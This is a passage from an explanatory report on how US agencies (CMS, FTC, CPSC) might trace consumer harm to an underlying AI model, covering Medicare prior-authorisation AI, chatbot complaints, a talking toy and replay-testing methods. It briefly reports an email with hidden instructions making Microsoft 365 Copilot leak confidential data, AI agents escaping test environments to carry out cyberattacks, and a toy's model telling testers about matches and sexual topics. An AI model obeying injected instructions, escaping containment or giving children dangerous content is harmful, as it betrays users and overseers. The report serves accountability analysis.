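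The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations got better data by demanding it from the insurers. It reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but the company also changed its procedures in those years, and the subcommittee didn't claim to know whether software or people caused the denials. It recommended that CMS collect prior authorisation figures for each type of service, because an increase like this one may not show up in a plan's overall denial rate.

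The court also hasn't settled whether nH Predict caused any particular denial. Its February 2025 ruling only decided which claims could proceed. The judge dismissed most because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

### WISeR, where CMS hires the AI companies itself

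Since 1 January 2026, CMS has been running its own experiment with AI reviews, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. ("Model" here means a payment scheme.) It covers more than a dozen procedures in Original Medicare, such as steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to Courthouse News, six companies review the prior authorisation requests, one per state: Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but then their state's company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

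CMS wrote the terms, so it could have asked for almost anything about the AI. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) has nine narrative questions, one of which deals directly with AI. Applicants had to describe their experience training AI, the "algorithm(s) and framework(s)" they planned to use, and how they would validate their software and manage its possible harms. The question didn't require them to name the underlying model's supplier or version. A company has to report a data or security incident within an hour, but the RFA sets no similar duty to report a change of model or a run of wrong recommendations.

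CMS mostly measures the outcome of each review. The companies report how many requests they approve and deny, how long decisions take, and how often they reverse a decision after a doctor resubmits. CMS audits whether their decisions follow Medicare's criteria, surveys doctors and patients, and may track later events such as emergency visits and deaths.

A clinician has to review every denial, but AI can approve a request without a clinician's review. This protects patients from some wrong denials but makes wrong approvals harder to find, since nobody appeals an approval. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), updated in May 2026, requires each denial letter to include a detailed explanation, but not to disclose whether AI took part. When a company reviews a claim before payment, it has to send its review log to the regional contractor for audit. The log could help an investigator if it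 recorded the software's recommendation and version, but the guide doesn't require either.

The payment scheme gives the companies little reason to look for wrongful denials. They earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment if the denial is overturned. If the patient never appeals or resubmits, a company earns as much from a wrongful denial as from a correct one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, puts the share at up to 20%, according to Courthouse News. According to the records, a poor quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. On a procedure that would have cost $5,000, a 20% share is $1,000 before other adjustments, and a company with a poor score would still get at least $900.

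### What CMS noticed in the first months

CMS found serious problems quickly. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six companies. On 6 February, five weeks after the launch, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. Later that month it wrote to Zyter, which had sent no decision letters, and to Innovaccer, whose online portal still didn't work. In March, it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

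Doctors and hospitals reported similar trouble. In April, 16 Washington hospitals told their state association that approvals were taking 15 to 20 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that one physician had a claim denied after Virtix had approved the treatment. Virtix called its early difficulties a natural part of a pilot. By June, doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous," according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

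Most of these problems have no clear connection with AI. A missing letter or a broken portal is an ordinary software or staffing failure, and Zyter told CMS that its problems had not affected clinical review. The most likely sign of a model fault is Virtix's denials, which EFF found outnumbered its approvals in the first three months. But Virtix may have read Medicare's criteria strictly, or doctors may not have been used to the paperwork, since a company can deny a request for missing documents as well as on medical grounds.

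A Washington Post analysis described by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) found that 62% of WISeR requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% nationally in Medicare Advantage. CMS chose the WISeR procedures because it considered them prone to waste, so a lower approval rate than for all Medicare Advantage care was to be expected. The rise after human review is more worrying, because it means that more than half of the requests that failed at first were later approved. It doesn't show whether the AI had been wrong or doctors had sent more documents.

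Ohio's early approval rate may contain almost no information about AI. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A rise in Ohio's denials later in the year could look like the result of a faulty update when the company had only started reviewing requests.

Exemptions will complicate the figures further. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), doctors with an approval rate of at least 90% on ten or more requests can skip the reviews from July, starting in Washington. Once they drop out, the denial rate will tend to rise even if the software stays the same, because the remaining doctors are those with lower approval rates or fewer requests.

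Under WISeR, unlike Medicare Advantage, CMS can compare the decisions of six companies that apply the same national criteria to some of the procedures. If one company began denying far more nerve stimulators than the other five, an official could ask why. But each company covers a different state, so the difference could come from its software, its clinicians or the local doctors. To separate these causes, CMS could have two companies review the same old requests.

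Outsiders know even less. House Democrats have asked when CMS will share the findings of its first audit of WISeR, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The records that EFF obtained include the six companies' applications, but in September 2026 EFF still had important unanswered questions about their AI. The programme may end early, because its current funding runs out on 11 December 2026 and a House committee has approved a bill that would bar further funding.

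### How an error in a shared model would look

A fault in a general-purpose model could affect several insurers at once, because many buy their AI from other companies. CMS's WISeR terms cite a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, in which 92% were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it, and 83% were working with other companies to build it into their processes. According to Digital Health Insights, critics of WISeR worry that the companies reviewing requests for Medicare Advantage plans now do the same for Original Medicare.

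In a hypothetical case, three insurers buy review software from different vendors, and all three products use the same model to summarise medical records. Medicare covers a certain injection only if simpler treatment has failed. On 1 July, the developer updates the model, and its summaries begin to leave out physiotherapy notes that are on scanned pages. Clinicians who read the summaries conclude that the patients never tried physiotherapy, and each insurer's denial rate for the injection rises from 10% to 20%.

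Each insurer handles 500,000 requests a year, of which 10,000 are for the injection, and normally denies 6% of all requests. In the second half of the year, it receives 5,000 injection requests and wrongly denies an extra 10% of them:

5,000 × 0.10 = 500 wrongful denials

Monthly figures for the injection alone would clearly show denials jumping from about 83 a month to about 167 at all three insurers, starting in the same month. An official would first have to rule out a change in Medicare's criteria or billing codes, which could have the same effect. If insurers that used other models showed no increase, the official would have good reason to suspect the shared model.

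If the clinicians read the full records and corrected the summaries, denials might not rise. But the reviews would take longer, so decision times could be the only sign of the fault.

### Would the published figures show it?

Plans had to publish their first prior authorisation figures by 31 March 2026, covering 2025. The duty comes from a rule that CMS finalised in early 2024. A Medicare Advantage insurer has to post the figures on its website for each of its contracts with CMS, and one contract can cover several plans. Applied to the invented insurers, with one contract each and KFF's rates for appeals, the figures would look like this:

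| Published figure | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests denied | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Share of requests approved after an appeal | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| Average and median decision time | Unchanged | Unchanged, if clinicians trust the summaries |

Nobody would investigate an increase of a tenth of a percentage point. The denial rate combines all services except drugs, so 500 wrongful denials of one injection can't be distinguished from the 30,000 other denials. It also covers a whole year, which hides the sudden change in July. The figures wouldn't come out until the following March, about nine months after the update, and an analyst would have to collect them from each insurer's website.

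A much larger fault could show up. If the update had doubled denials for every service from July, the yearly rate would have risen from 6% to 9% at all three insurers, and someone comparing them would probably notice. But the rates wouldn't show what the three had in common. The insurers might not know either, since each bought its software from a different vendor, and CMS has no list of the models those vendors use.

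## Can the FTC trace consumer harm to a model?

The FTC can go further up the supply chain than CMS. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, lets it investigate a shop, the company that built the shop's chatbot and the developer of the underlying model in one case.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on the type of product, so a model developer that stays outside device law by making no medical claims is still within the FTC's authority.

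The tests don't require the agency to find a technical cause either. Suppose a company advertises a homework helper as safe for ten-year-olds, and the program tells them how to make fireworks. The advertisement is misleading whether the fault lies in the model, the company's instructions or a missing filter. The FTC could win the case and stop the advertisement without finding out which was at fault, and the same model might go on explaining how to make fireworks in other products.

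The FTC usually acts after the harm because it doesn't test or approve products before sale. Its authority covers practices "likely to cause" harm, so it could step in before anyone got hurt, but it normally starts gathering evidence only after hearing of a dangerous product from complaints, journalists or other agencies.

### What people have complained about

People can complain to the FTC online or by phone. Their reports go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that also takes reports from other agencies and consumer organisations. It receives more than 6 million reports a year, many of them about fraud and identity theft. Law enforcement agencies can search it, but the public can't, although the public can search the FDA's device reports. The FTC uses the database to look for patterns and doesn't try to resolve individual complaints.

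FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against large AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, about deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content, among other things. The complaints became public because journalists requested them under freedom of information law.

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers 93 complaints, all about ChatGPT, from roughly the year before August 2025. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription. Others reported harm from following bad advice, including a sick dog and burned skin. The most serious complaints were about mental health. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having delusions, to stop taking his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

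ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 93 complaints is very few, but that doesn't mean harm was rare. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot has little reason to think of reporting it on a website called ReportFraud. The complaints also don't prove that ChatGPT caused what people described, because the FTC doesn't verify reports before it stores them.

Nothing published about the FTC's complaint form suggests that it has a field for the underlying model. This matters less with ChatGPT, because the company named in the complaint also trained the model. The complaint's date can sometimes rule out a version. The Utah complaint, for instance, came before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so that update can't explain it. A parent complaining about a talking toy would name the toy, and the FTC would have to ask the toymaker which model it used.

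### The orders to seven chatbot companies

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can order companies to answer questions in writing even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. A study based on these orders usually covers five to ten companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel its order, and the FTC can go to court if a company doesn't comply.

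In September 2025, the FTC (2025) voted 3–0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The resolution behind the orders said chatbots might, for example, instruct children on violent acts or draw them into indecent role-play.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* uses a broad definition of a companion. It covers any generative AI program that can simulate human conversation by offering, for example, emotional support, advice or entertainment, whether on a website, in an app or in a device. Companies had 45 days to reply, and most questions went back to January 2022. Several of them ask for exactly what the FDA's report form and CMS's audits leave out:

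| What the order asks for | How it could help trace a fault |
|---|---|
| The AI model in each product, its dates, and the outside developer if there is one | Names the model and the company to question next |
| System prompts, filters and stored chat history | Helps separate the model from what the product maker added |
| Contracts with outside companies that help produce the answers | Could show who promised to monitor what |
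| Versions, launch dates and tests before launch | Shows whether a change came before the harm |
| Monthly numbers of users, by age group | Lets the FTC calculate rates |
| Monthly numbers of complaints, by topic and age group | Shows sudden rises |
| The date of each answer that the company has linked to harm or a common complaint | Can be matched to the version in use |

Under the order, a company that couldn't answer a question had 14 days to tell the FTC who could. So a product maker that didn't know how its rented model had been trained would have to give the FTC the developer's name and address.

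Suppose complaints about a chatbot's dangerous advice rise from 40 in May to 120 in June, while its monthly users grow from 2 million to 3 million. Complaints per million users double from 20 to 40, so user growth explains only part of the increase. If the company switched to a new model on 1 June, that switch gives an FTC official a good lead.

Snap, one of the seven recipients, built its chatbot, My AI, on OpenAI's technology and later also used Google's Gemini models. OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, received orders too, so the FTC could compare Snap's records with those of its suppliers.

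The comparison would be rough. Each company can sort complaints into its own categories, and the order's "common complaint topics" exclude technical glitches. A company that classified garbled answers as glitches could therefore leave them off its list, even if a faulty update had caused them. For harmful answers, the order requires the date but not the model version, so the FTC couldn't tell which version was responsible if a company was running two at once. The replies also wouldn't cover updates released after a company had finished answering.

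### What has come of the orders

The first replies were arriving by November 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*. The following June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report sometime in 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years. However, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers about a year after ordering the companies to provide information.

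The report may not trace any harm to a particular model. The FTC has to present confidential business information in aggregate or without names, so the public might learn that complaints rose after some updates but not which companies released them. DLA Piper says the FTC doesn't use the replies for law enforcement, although they can influence which cases it brings later. An official who found evidence of a dangerous model in the replies would probably have to open an investigation and demand that evidence again.

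Ferguson told MLex that he didn't want "to learn about the market through enforcement". This has some merit, since a poorly understood market leads to bad cases. But by then families and vulnerable users had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies. Lima-Strong (2026) also reported that the FTC had only two of its five commissioners in April 2026.

Some of the evidence may be sold before the study is finished. Character Technologies is in bankruptcy, and a bidder has offered $10 million for assets including the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. A buyer that deleted old chats to protect users' privacy would also delete the best record of what the chatbot had told them.

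The FTC then moved faster on the model developers. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its version of subpoenas, which it uses to gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to Cunningham (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

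These demands show that the agency can reach a model developer without going through a product maker. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect a faulty model, because the investigation followed incidents that the companies had reported themselves. In those incidents, AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

State attorneys general can use similar laws without waiting for the FTC. Curi reported that a group of them sued OpenAI the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. As in the homework example, the claim is mainly about what the company told people, so a court might decide it without learning which part of the system failed.

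### Snap's My AI

Snap launched a chatbot called My AI inside its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. On 16 January 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the chatbot's alleged "risks and harms" to young users.

According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the case began when staff reviewed whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. ConsumerAffairs explains that the settlement was about messages that didn't disappear as promised. The case didn't come from a pattern of complaints about AI. Most product makers have no such settlement, so the agency would have had no routine reason to look at their chatbots.

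Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC must refer a case when a company has broken a settlement or the agency wants civil penalties. The three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the Snap case. Ferguson, then a commissioner, took no part in what he called a "farcical closed meeting". He also pointed out that the FTC doesn't normally announce a referral before the complaint is filed in court (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). Snap told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was based on inaccuracies.

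Four days later a new administration took office, and Ferguson became chairman. There is no public sign that the Justice Department ever filed the case. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) noted that the complaint was secret when the FTC announced it. It doesn't appear to have been made public since.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FTC examined the model underneath My AI. Its statement refers to Snap's "deployment" of the chatbot, which suggests a case about Snap's own choices, such as offering it to teenagers. That case could have been sound without any finding about OpenAI's model. But if the model was part of the problem, the FTC may have collected evidence of it that the makers of other products never heard about.

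### The teddy bear that talked about matches

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had more success in public. In November 2025, it published tests of four talking toys for children. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and went on to discuss graphic sexual topics, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that Kumma also explained how to light the matches.

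The testers were adults, and they had raised some of the sexual subjects themselves. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that they acknowledged a child would be unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask the same follow-up questions. But they were surprised by how readily the toy introduced new explicit ideas. The tests show that Kumma could say such things but don't measure how often it said them to children.

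PIRG announced on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. OpenAI told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that those rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. But the suspension came after a consumer group had published its findings.

Kumma was an unusually easy product to trace. The testers had the toy and could repeat their questions. People outside FoloToy knew that it could run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because the toy reached GPT-4o through an API, OpenAI could find FoloToy's account and suspend it. If FoloToy had run its own copy of a model, the model's developer would have had no account to suspend.

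Even so, nobody publicly established what had gone wrong. Gizmodo reported that Kumma drew on models from several companies, so an investigator would first have to check which model had produced each bad answer. If it was GPT-4o, the investigator could then repeat the question with and without FoloToy's instructions. If the answers were bad both times, toys from other companies might have the same fault. Bad answers only with the instructions would point to FoloToy, or to how easily a product maker could override the model's safeguards. OpenAI treated the matter as a customer breaking its rules, which was a reasonable basis for stopping the toy quickly but doesn't show what caused the bad answers.

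The FTC could have investigated FoloToy for what the company told parents, and the agency's definition of a companion covers a program in a device. But it had sent none of its seven orders to a toymaker. In March 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the FTC to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices by companies selling AI toys. These companies often claim educational benefits without evidence.

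### What the toy regulator can do

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for toys. Makers, importers and sellers must tell it within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC can demand information, negotiate or order a recall, and work with customs to stop dangerous toys at the border, which matters when the maker is in Singapore.

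The CPSC's powers concern the risk of death, injury or illness, and the federal toy standard deals with hazards such as small parts, toxic materials and batteries. A bear that overheats clearly falls within those powers. A bear that teaches a child to light a match plausibly does too, because the burn would be a physical injury, though the CPSC would have to argue that bad advice can be a product defect. Sexual conversation fits the law much less well. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told CNN that AI toys were "practically unregulated", which is roughly right for what the toys say but not for how manufacturers build them.

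A recall would also have removed only Kumma, the bear. The CPSC could have asked FoloToy which model it used, but the agency's power over the model's developer is doubtful, because a model sold to businesses through an API isn't obviously a consumer product or part of one. OpenAI could cut off Kumma's access to its models almost at once, and could have done the same to any other toy with the same problem. Only the FTC clearly has the authority to ask OpenAI whether other toys had that problem.

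### Is a supplier responsible for what its customers do?

The FTC can question a model developer but may not be able to hold it liable. In one well-known case, the agency tested whether an AI supplier could be held liable, then changed its mind.

Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce many kinds of text, including reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the review feature turned a few words from the user into a detailed, genuine-sounding review, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC argued that the feature's "likely only use" was to create fake reviews. Rytr hadn't posted any reviews itself. The FTC relied partly on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company can be liable for giving others the tools to deceive (JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior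 Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*). Rytr didn't admit liability, but in December 2024 it accepted an order that banned it from selling any service that generates reviews.

Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner dissented. Ferguson objected to treating a generative AI tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's agreement. According to Inside Privacy, the agency now found that the alleged facts didn't break the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation because it gave consumers no benefit. This was the first reversal under the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the agency to review its past orders. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said it was wrong to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner",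 in a statement quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird.

The case for the reversal is strongest for general-purpose tools. A program that can write a fake review can also help a real customer write an honest one. The FTC's complaint was about what subscribers could do with the text rather than proof that particular shoppers were deceived. If suppliers were liable for every possible misuse, they might refuse many legitimate requests or stop serving small customers they couldn't check.

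On the other side, the supplier is often the only company that can see the full extent of the misuse. A shopper can't tell that a single review is fake, but Rytr could see that one account had generated thousands. Pursuing subscribers one by one would take the FTC far longer than getting Rytr to change the feature, and it wouldn't stop new subscribers from doing the same. A middle position would hold a supplier liable when it knew of widespread deception, or had obvious signs of it, and did nothing. That would protect most suppliers of general-purpose models.

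When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it said it would continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law or who deceive people about what their AI can do, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the reversal as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what customers might do.

That leaves room for a case about a faulty model. Rytr's tool worked as designed, and the worry was that dishonest people would use it. When an honest shop uses a model as its developer intended and the model generates a false refund policy, the customer's loss is real rather than speculative. The FTC would still have to show that the developer's own conduct was unfair or deceptive, which would be hard if the shop had ignored the developer's warning about such errors.

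A developer's public promises may give the FTC an easier basis for a case. In July 2026, the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer consumers' questions, after allegations of political bias in chatbots (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)). If a developer advertises its model as neutral, accurate or safe for children, the FTC can check that claim by testing the model. It can also check OpenAI's statement that it monitors every developer who uses its API, by demanding the monitoring records. If the records showed hardly any monitoring, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case against OpenAI without having to decide who was responsible for the teddy bear.

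## Can anyone outside the developer show that the model was at fault?

The FTC can make a model developer hand over records, but someone then has to work out from them whether the model caused the harm. Suppose a hospital uses a program built on a rented model to write instructions for patients going home, and one patient's sheet says to take 50 mg of a drug when the doctor prescribed 5 mg. The sheet would look the same whether the model misread the prescription, the hospital's system supplied an old record that said 50 mg, or the product maker's instructions told the model to fill any gaps with a standard dose.

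### The records and who holds them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an incident involving an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Most of the list applies equally to a program that only writes text.

They sort causes into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear request or a faulty document. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking a line of the prescription, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. One incident can have causes from all three groups. For example, an ambiguous record might lead to a wrong dose only because the standing instructions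 require the model to fill gaps.

For a product that uses an API, the evidence would typically be spread out like this:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the answer | Product maker, perhaps the user | What the program actually wrote |
| The product's instructions | Product maker | Whether they invited the error |
| Retrieved documents | Product maker or deployer | Whether the information was wrong or out of date |
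| Tool records, including error messages | Product maker and the tool's operator | Whether a tool failed or returned bad data |
| Model version and settings | Product maker, if it stored them, or whoever runs the model | Whether a rerun is a fair copy of the original |
| The model's written reasoning | Often only the model developer | Where the error may have begun |
| Dated changes to the model | Model developer | Whether an update came before the harm |
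| Server records | Whoever runs the model | Whether the request went through a faulty machine |

In the hospital case, the full input might settle the question in minutes. If the text that reached the model contains 50 mg, the model copied it correctly and the error is in the hospital's records. If the only dose in it is 5 mg, the error could have come from the model, its settings, its servers or the product maker's instructions, and someone has to run tests to find out which.

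The model's written reasoning, such as a line saying "the record gives 50 mg", can suggest where to look, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

Public accounts of a failure seldom contain enough detail to show whether the model was at fault. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had let the email through, but not whether the model had failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's request or had complied with commands it had identified as malicious. To determine that, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

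The most complete record of the input may also disappear quickly. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely, which hospitals have good reason to want. If the program is a medical device, its maker normally has 30 days to report the patient's overdose to the FDA after hearing of it. If the maker hears two weeks after the hospital printed the sheet, its report could arrive on day 44, two weeks after the developer deleted its copy.

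A further problem with agents is that several may have worked on the same patient's file. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes IDs that would link an action to one running copy of an agent and, if necessary, to a person or company that is accountable for it. An ID would show which agent changed the dose, but not why.

### Swapping the model, then the product

A replay test runs the same inputs again with one thing changed. To find out whether a model update made the hospital's program worse, an investigator could do the following:

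1. Collect 500 prescriptions, with the full text that the program sends to the model for each.
2. Run them through the program on the old model version and count the wrong doses.
3. Run them on the new version, keeping the instructions, documents and settings the same.
4. Repeat both runs with the product maker's instructions replaced by plain ones that ask for the same task.

If the old version makes 10 errors and the new one makes 25, the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. A standard test divides that gap by the variation to expect from chance:

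z = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.6

The 0.035 is the error rate in all 1,000 runs together. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 100, so the new version is probably worse.

With 2 errors in 100 runs against 5 in 100, the rates are still 2% and 5%, but z is only about 1.2. If the true error rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the result is inconclusive.

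An investigator who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a large gap. In 20 separate comparisons between equally good versions, the chance of at least one gap as large as the first is about 18%. It therefore matters whether the investigator chose the comparison before seeing the results.

The last step of the test shows whether the errors depend on the product. The four sets of runs might come out like this:

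| Errors in 500 runs | Product maker's instructions | Plain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 10 | 9 |
| New model version | 25 | 24 |

These figures point to the model, because errors rise with the new version whatever the instructions. If the 24 were a 9, the new version would cause harm only when combined with this product's instructions. The product maker could then truthfully say that it had changed nothing, and the developer could truthfully say that the new version worked well elsewhere. An agency would at least know that either company could fix the problem.

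In a real example, Anthropic investigated Claude Code in April 2026 and traced a 3% loss to an instruction. Anthropic reported that the loss appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it was tied to the instruction rather than the model version. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no loss, and Anthropic found it only with a broader set of tests. A replay test can also miss a fault if it covers too few cases.

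Outsiders had already noticed that Claude Code was getting worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". An expert user could see the decline without knowing which change caused it.

### Random answers and retired versions

Someone who repeats a question may not get the same wrong answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the exact model version, the temperature, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

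Even with all of these, an exact replay may fail. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software and hardware running a model introduce small numerical differences that affect its text. These effects are regular enough to identify the serving software and the hardware platform from the answers. An investigator who runs the right version on different machines is therefore not running quite the same test.

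The wording of the input matters too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors of clinicians and language models, cites research in which a model's accuracy changed when the same clinical information came in a different order. Someone who rebuilds the input from a summary of the case may therefore test the model on a different question.

Because a model's output can vary between runs, the practical approach is to count errors over many runs rather than wait for the original error to reappear. But even zero errors in 500 runs wouldn't rule out a fault in the model. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, which in a program handling 50,000 conversations a month would mean up to about 300 errors.

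An investigator can measure randomness in a model's output, but can't test a retired version unless someone still has a copy. Koenecke and colleagues had evidence against Whisper largely because they ran their first tests before it stopped producing most of the invented text.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) also warns that unreported updates by the providers could have contributed to changes in answers between its repeat runs, which took place on different dates. Researchers who planned their tests in advance couldn't rule this out, and an agency that starts investigating months after an injury will find it even harder.

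The product maker's stored answers are the best substitute. An investigator could check 500 of them against the prescriptions and compare their error rate with that of new runs on the same prescriptions.

### Looking for a pattern across reports

A replay test can only be run once a particular model is suspected. An agency that has only reports can look for a suspect with the proportional reporting ratio, a measure from drug safety. Applied to models, it compares how often one kind of complaint occurs among reports about a particular model with how often it occurs among all other reports.

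Imagine an agency with 10,000 reports about AI products. Of these, 500 concern products that run on one model, and 40 of the 500 describe fabricated content, such as an invented allergy:

| | Fabricated content | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products on the model | a = 40 | b = 460 | 500 |
| All other products | c = 190 | d = 9,310 | 9,500 |

The ratio is:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/500) / (190/9,500) = 8% / 2% = 4

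If the model's products resembled the others, about 10 of their 500 reports would describe fabrications. Drug-safety analysts commonly follow up when the ratio of actual to expected reports is at least 2 and there are at least three cases, so this model would easily qualify.

If the same 500 reports were split evenly over 20 products, each product would have 25 reports, two of them describing fabrications. Each product's ratio would still be about 3.5, but none would reach the usual minimum of three cases, so an analyst searching by product would flag none of them. Seeing the 40 cases together would require grouping the reports by model, and the FDA's report form has no field for the model.

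Reports that name the model in their free text could fill part of the gap. If reporters name the model in one report in five, regardless of the complaint, the analyst can link 100 reports to it, including eight about fabrications. The ratio falls only slightly, to about 3.6.

It is much worse if the naming depends on the complaint. Take a model that is no worse than the rest, so that 10 of its 500 reports describe fabrications. People have read that chatbots make things up, so they name the model in half of those 10 reports but in only a tenth of the other 490. The analyst sees 54 reports that name the model, five of them about fabrications:

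(5/54) / (195/9,946) ≈ 4.7

An ordinary model now looks worse than the faulty one in the earlier example.

A high ratio can also mislead because it compares shares of reports rather than rates of harm, and so depends on the number of other complaints about the same products. If product makers repaired a login fault and the 460 other reports fell to 160, the ratio would rise from 4 to 10 with no additional fabrications. The kind of product matters too, since programs that write notes have more opportunity to invent things than programs that measure tumours. The fairest comparison is therefore with note-writing programs built on other models.

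Reports with the same label may not even describe the same fault. An agency might find that "fabricated content" covers a model's invention, a hospital's mix-up of two patients' files and a doctor's typing mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes a similar point about doctors and language models. Both fix on a first impression, but giving their errors the same name doesn't prove that the errors are alike. A high ratio is a good reason to read the 40 reports and begin replay tests, but it can't replace either step.

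### Working out which model a product uses

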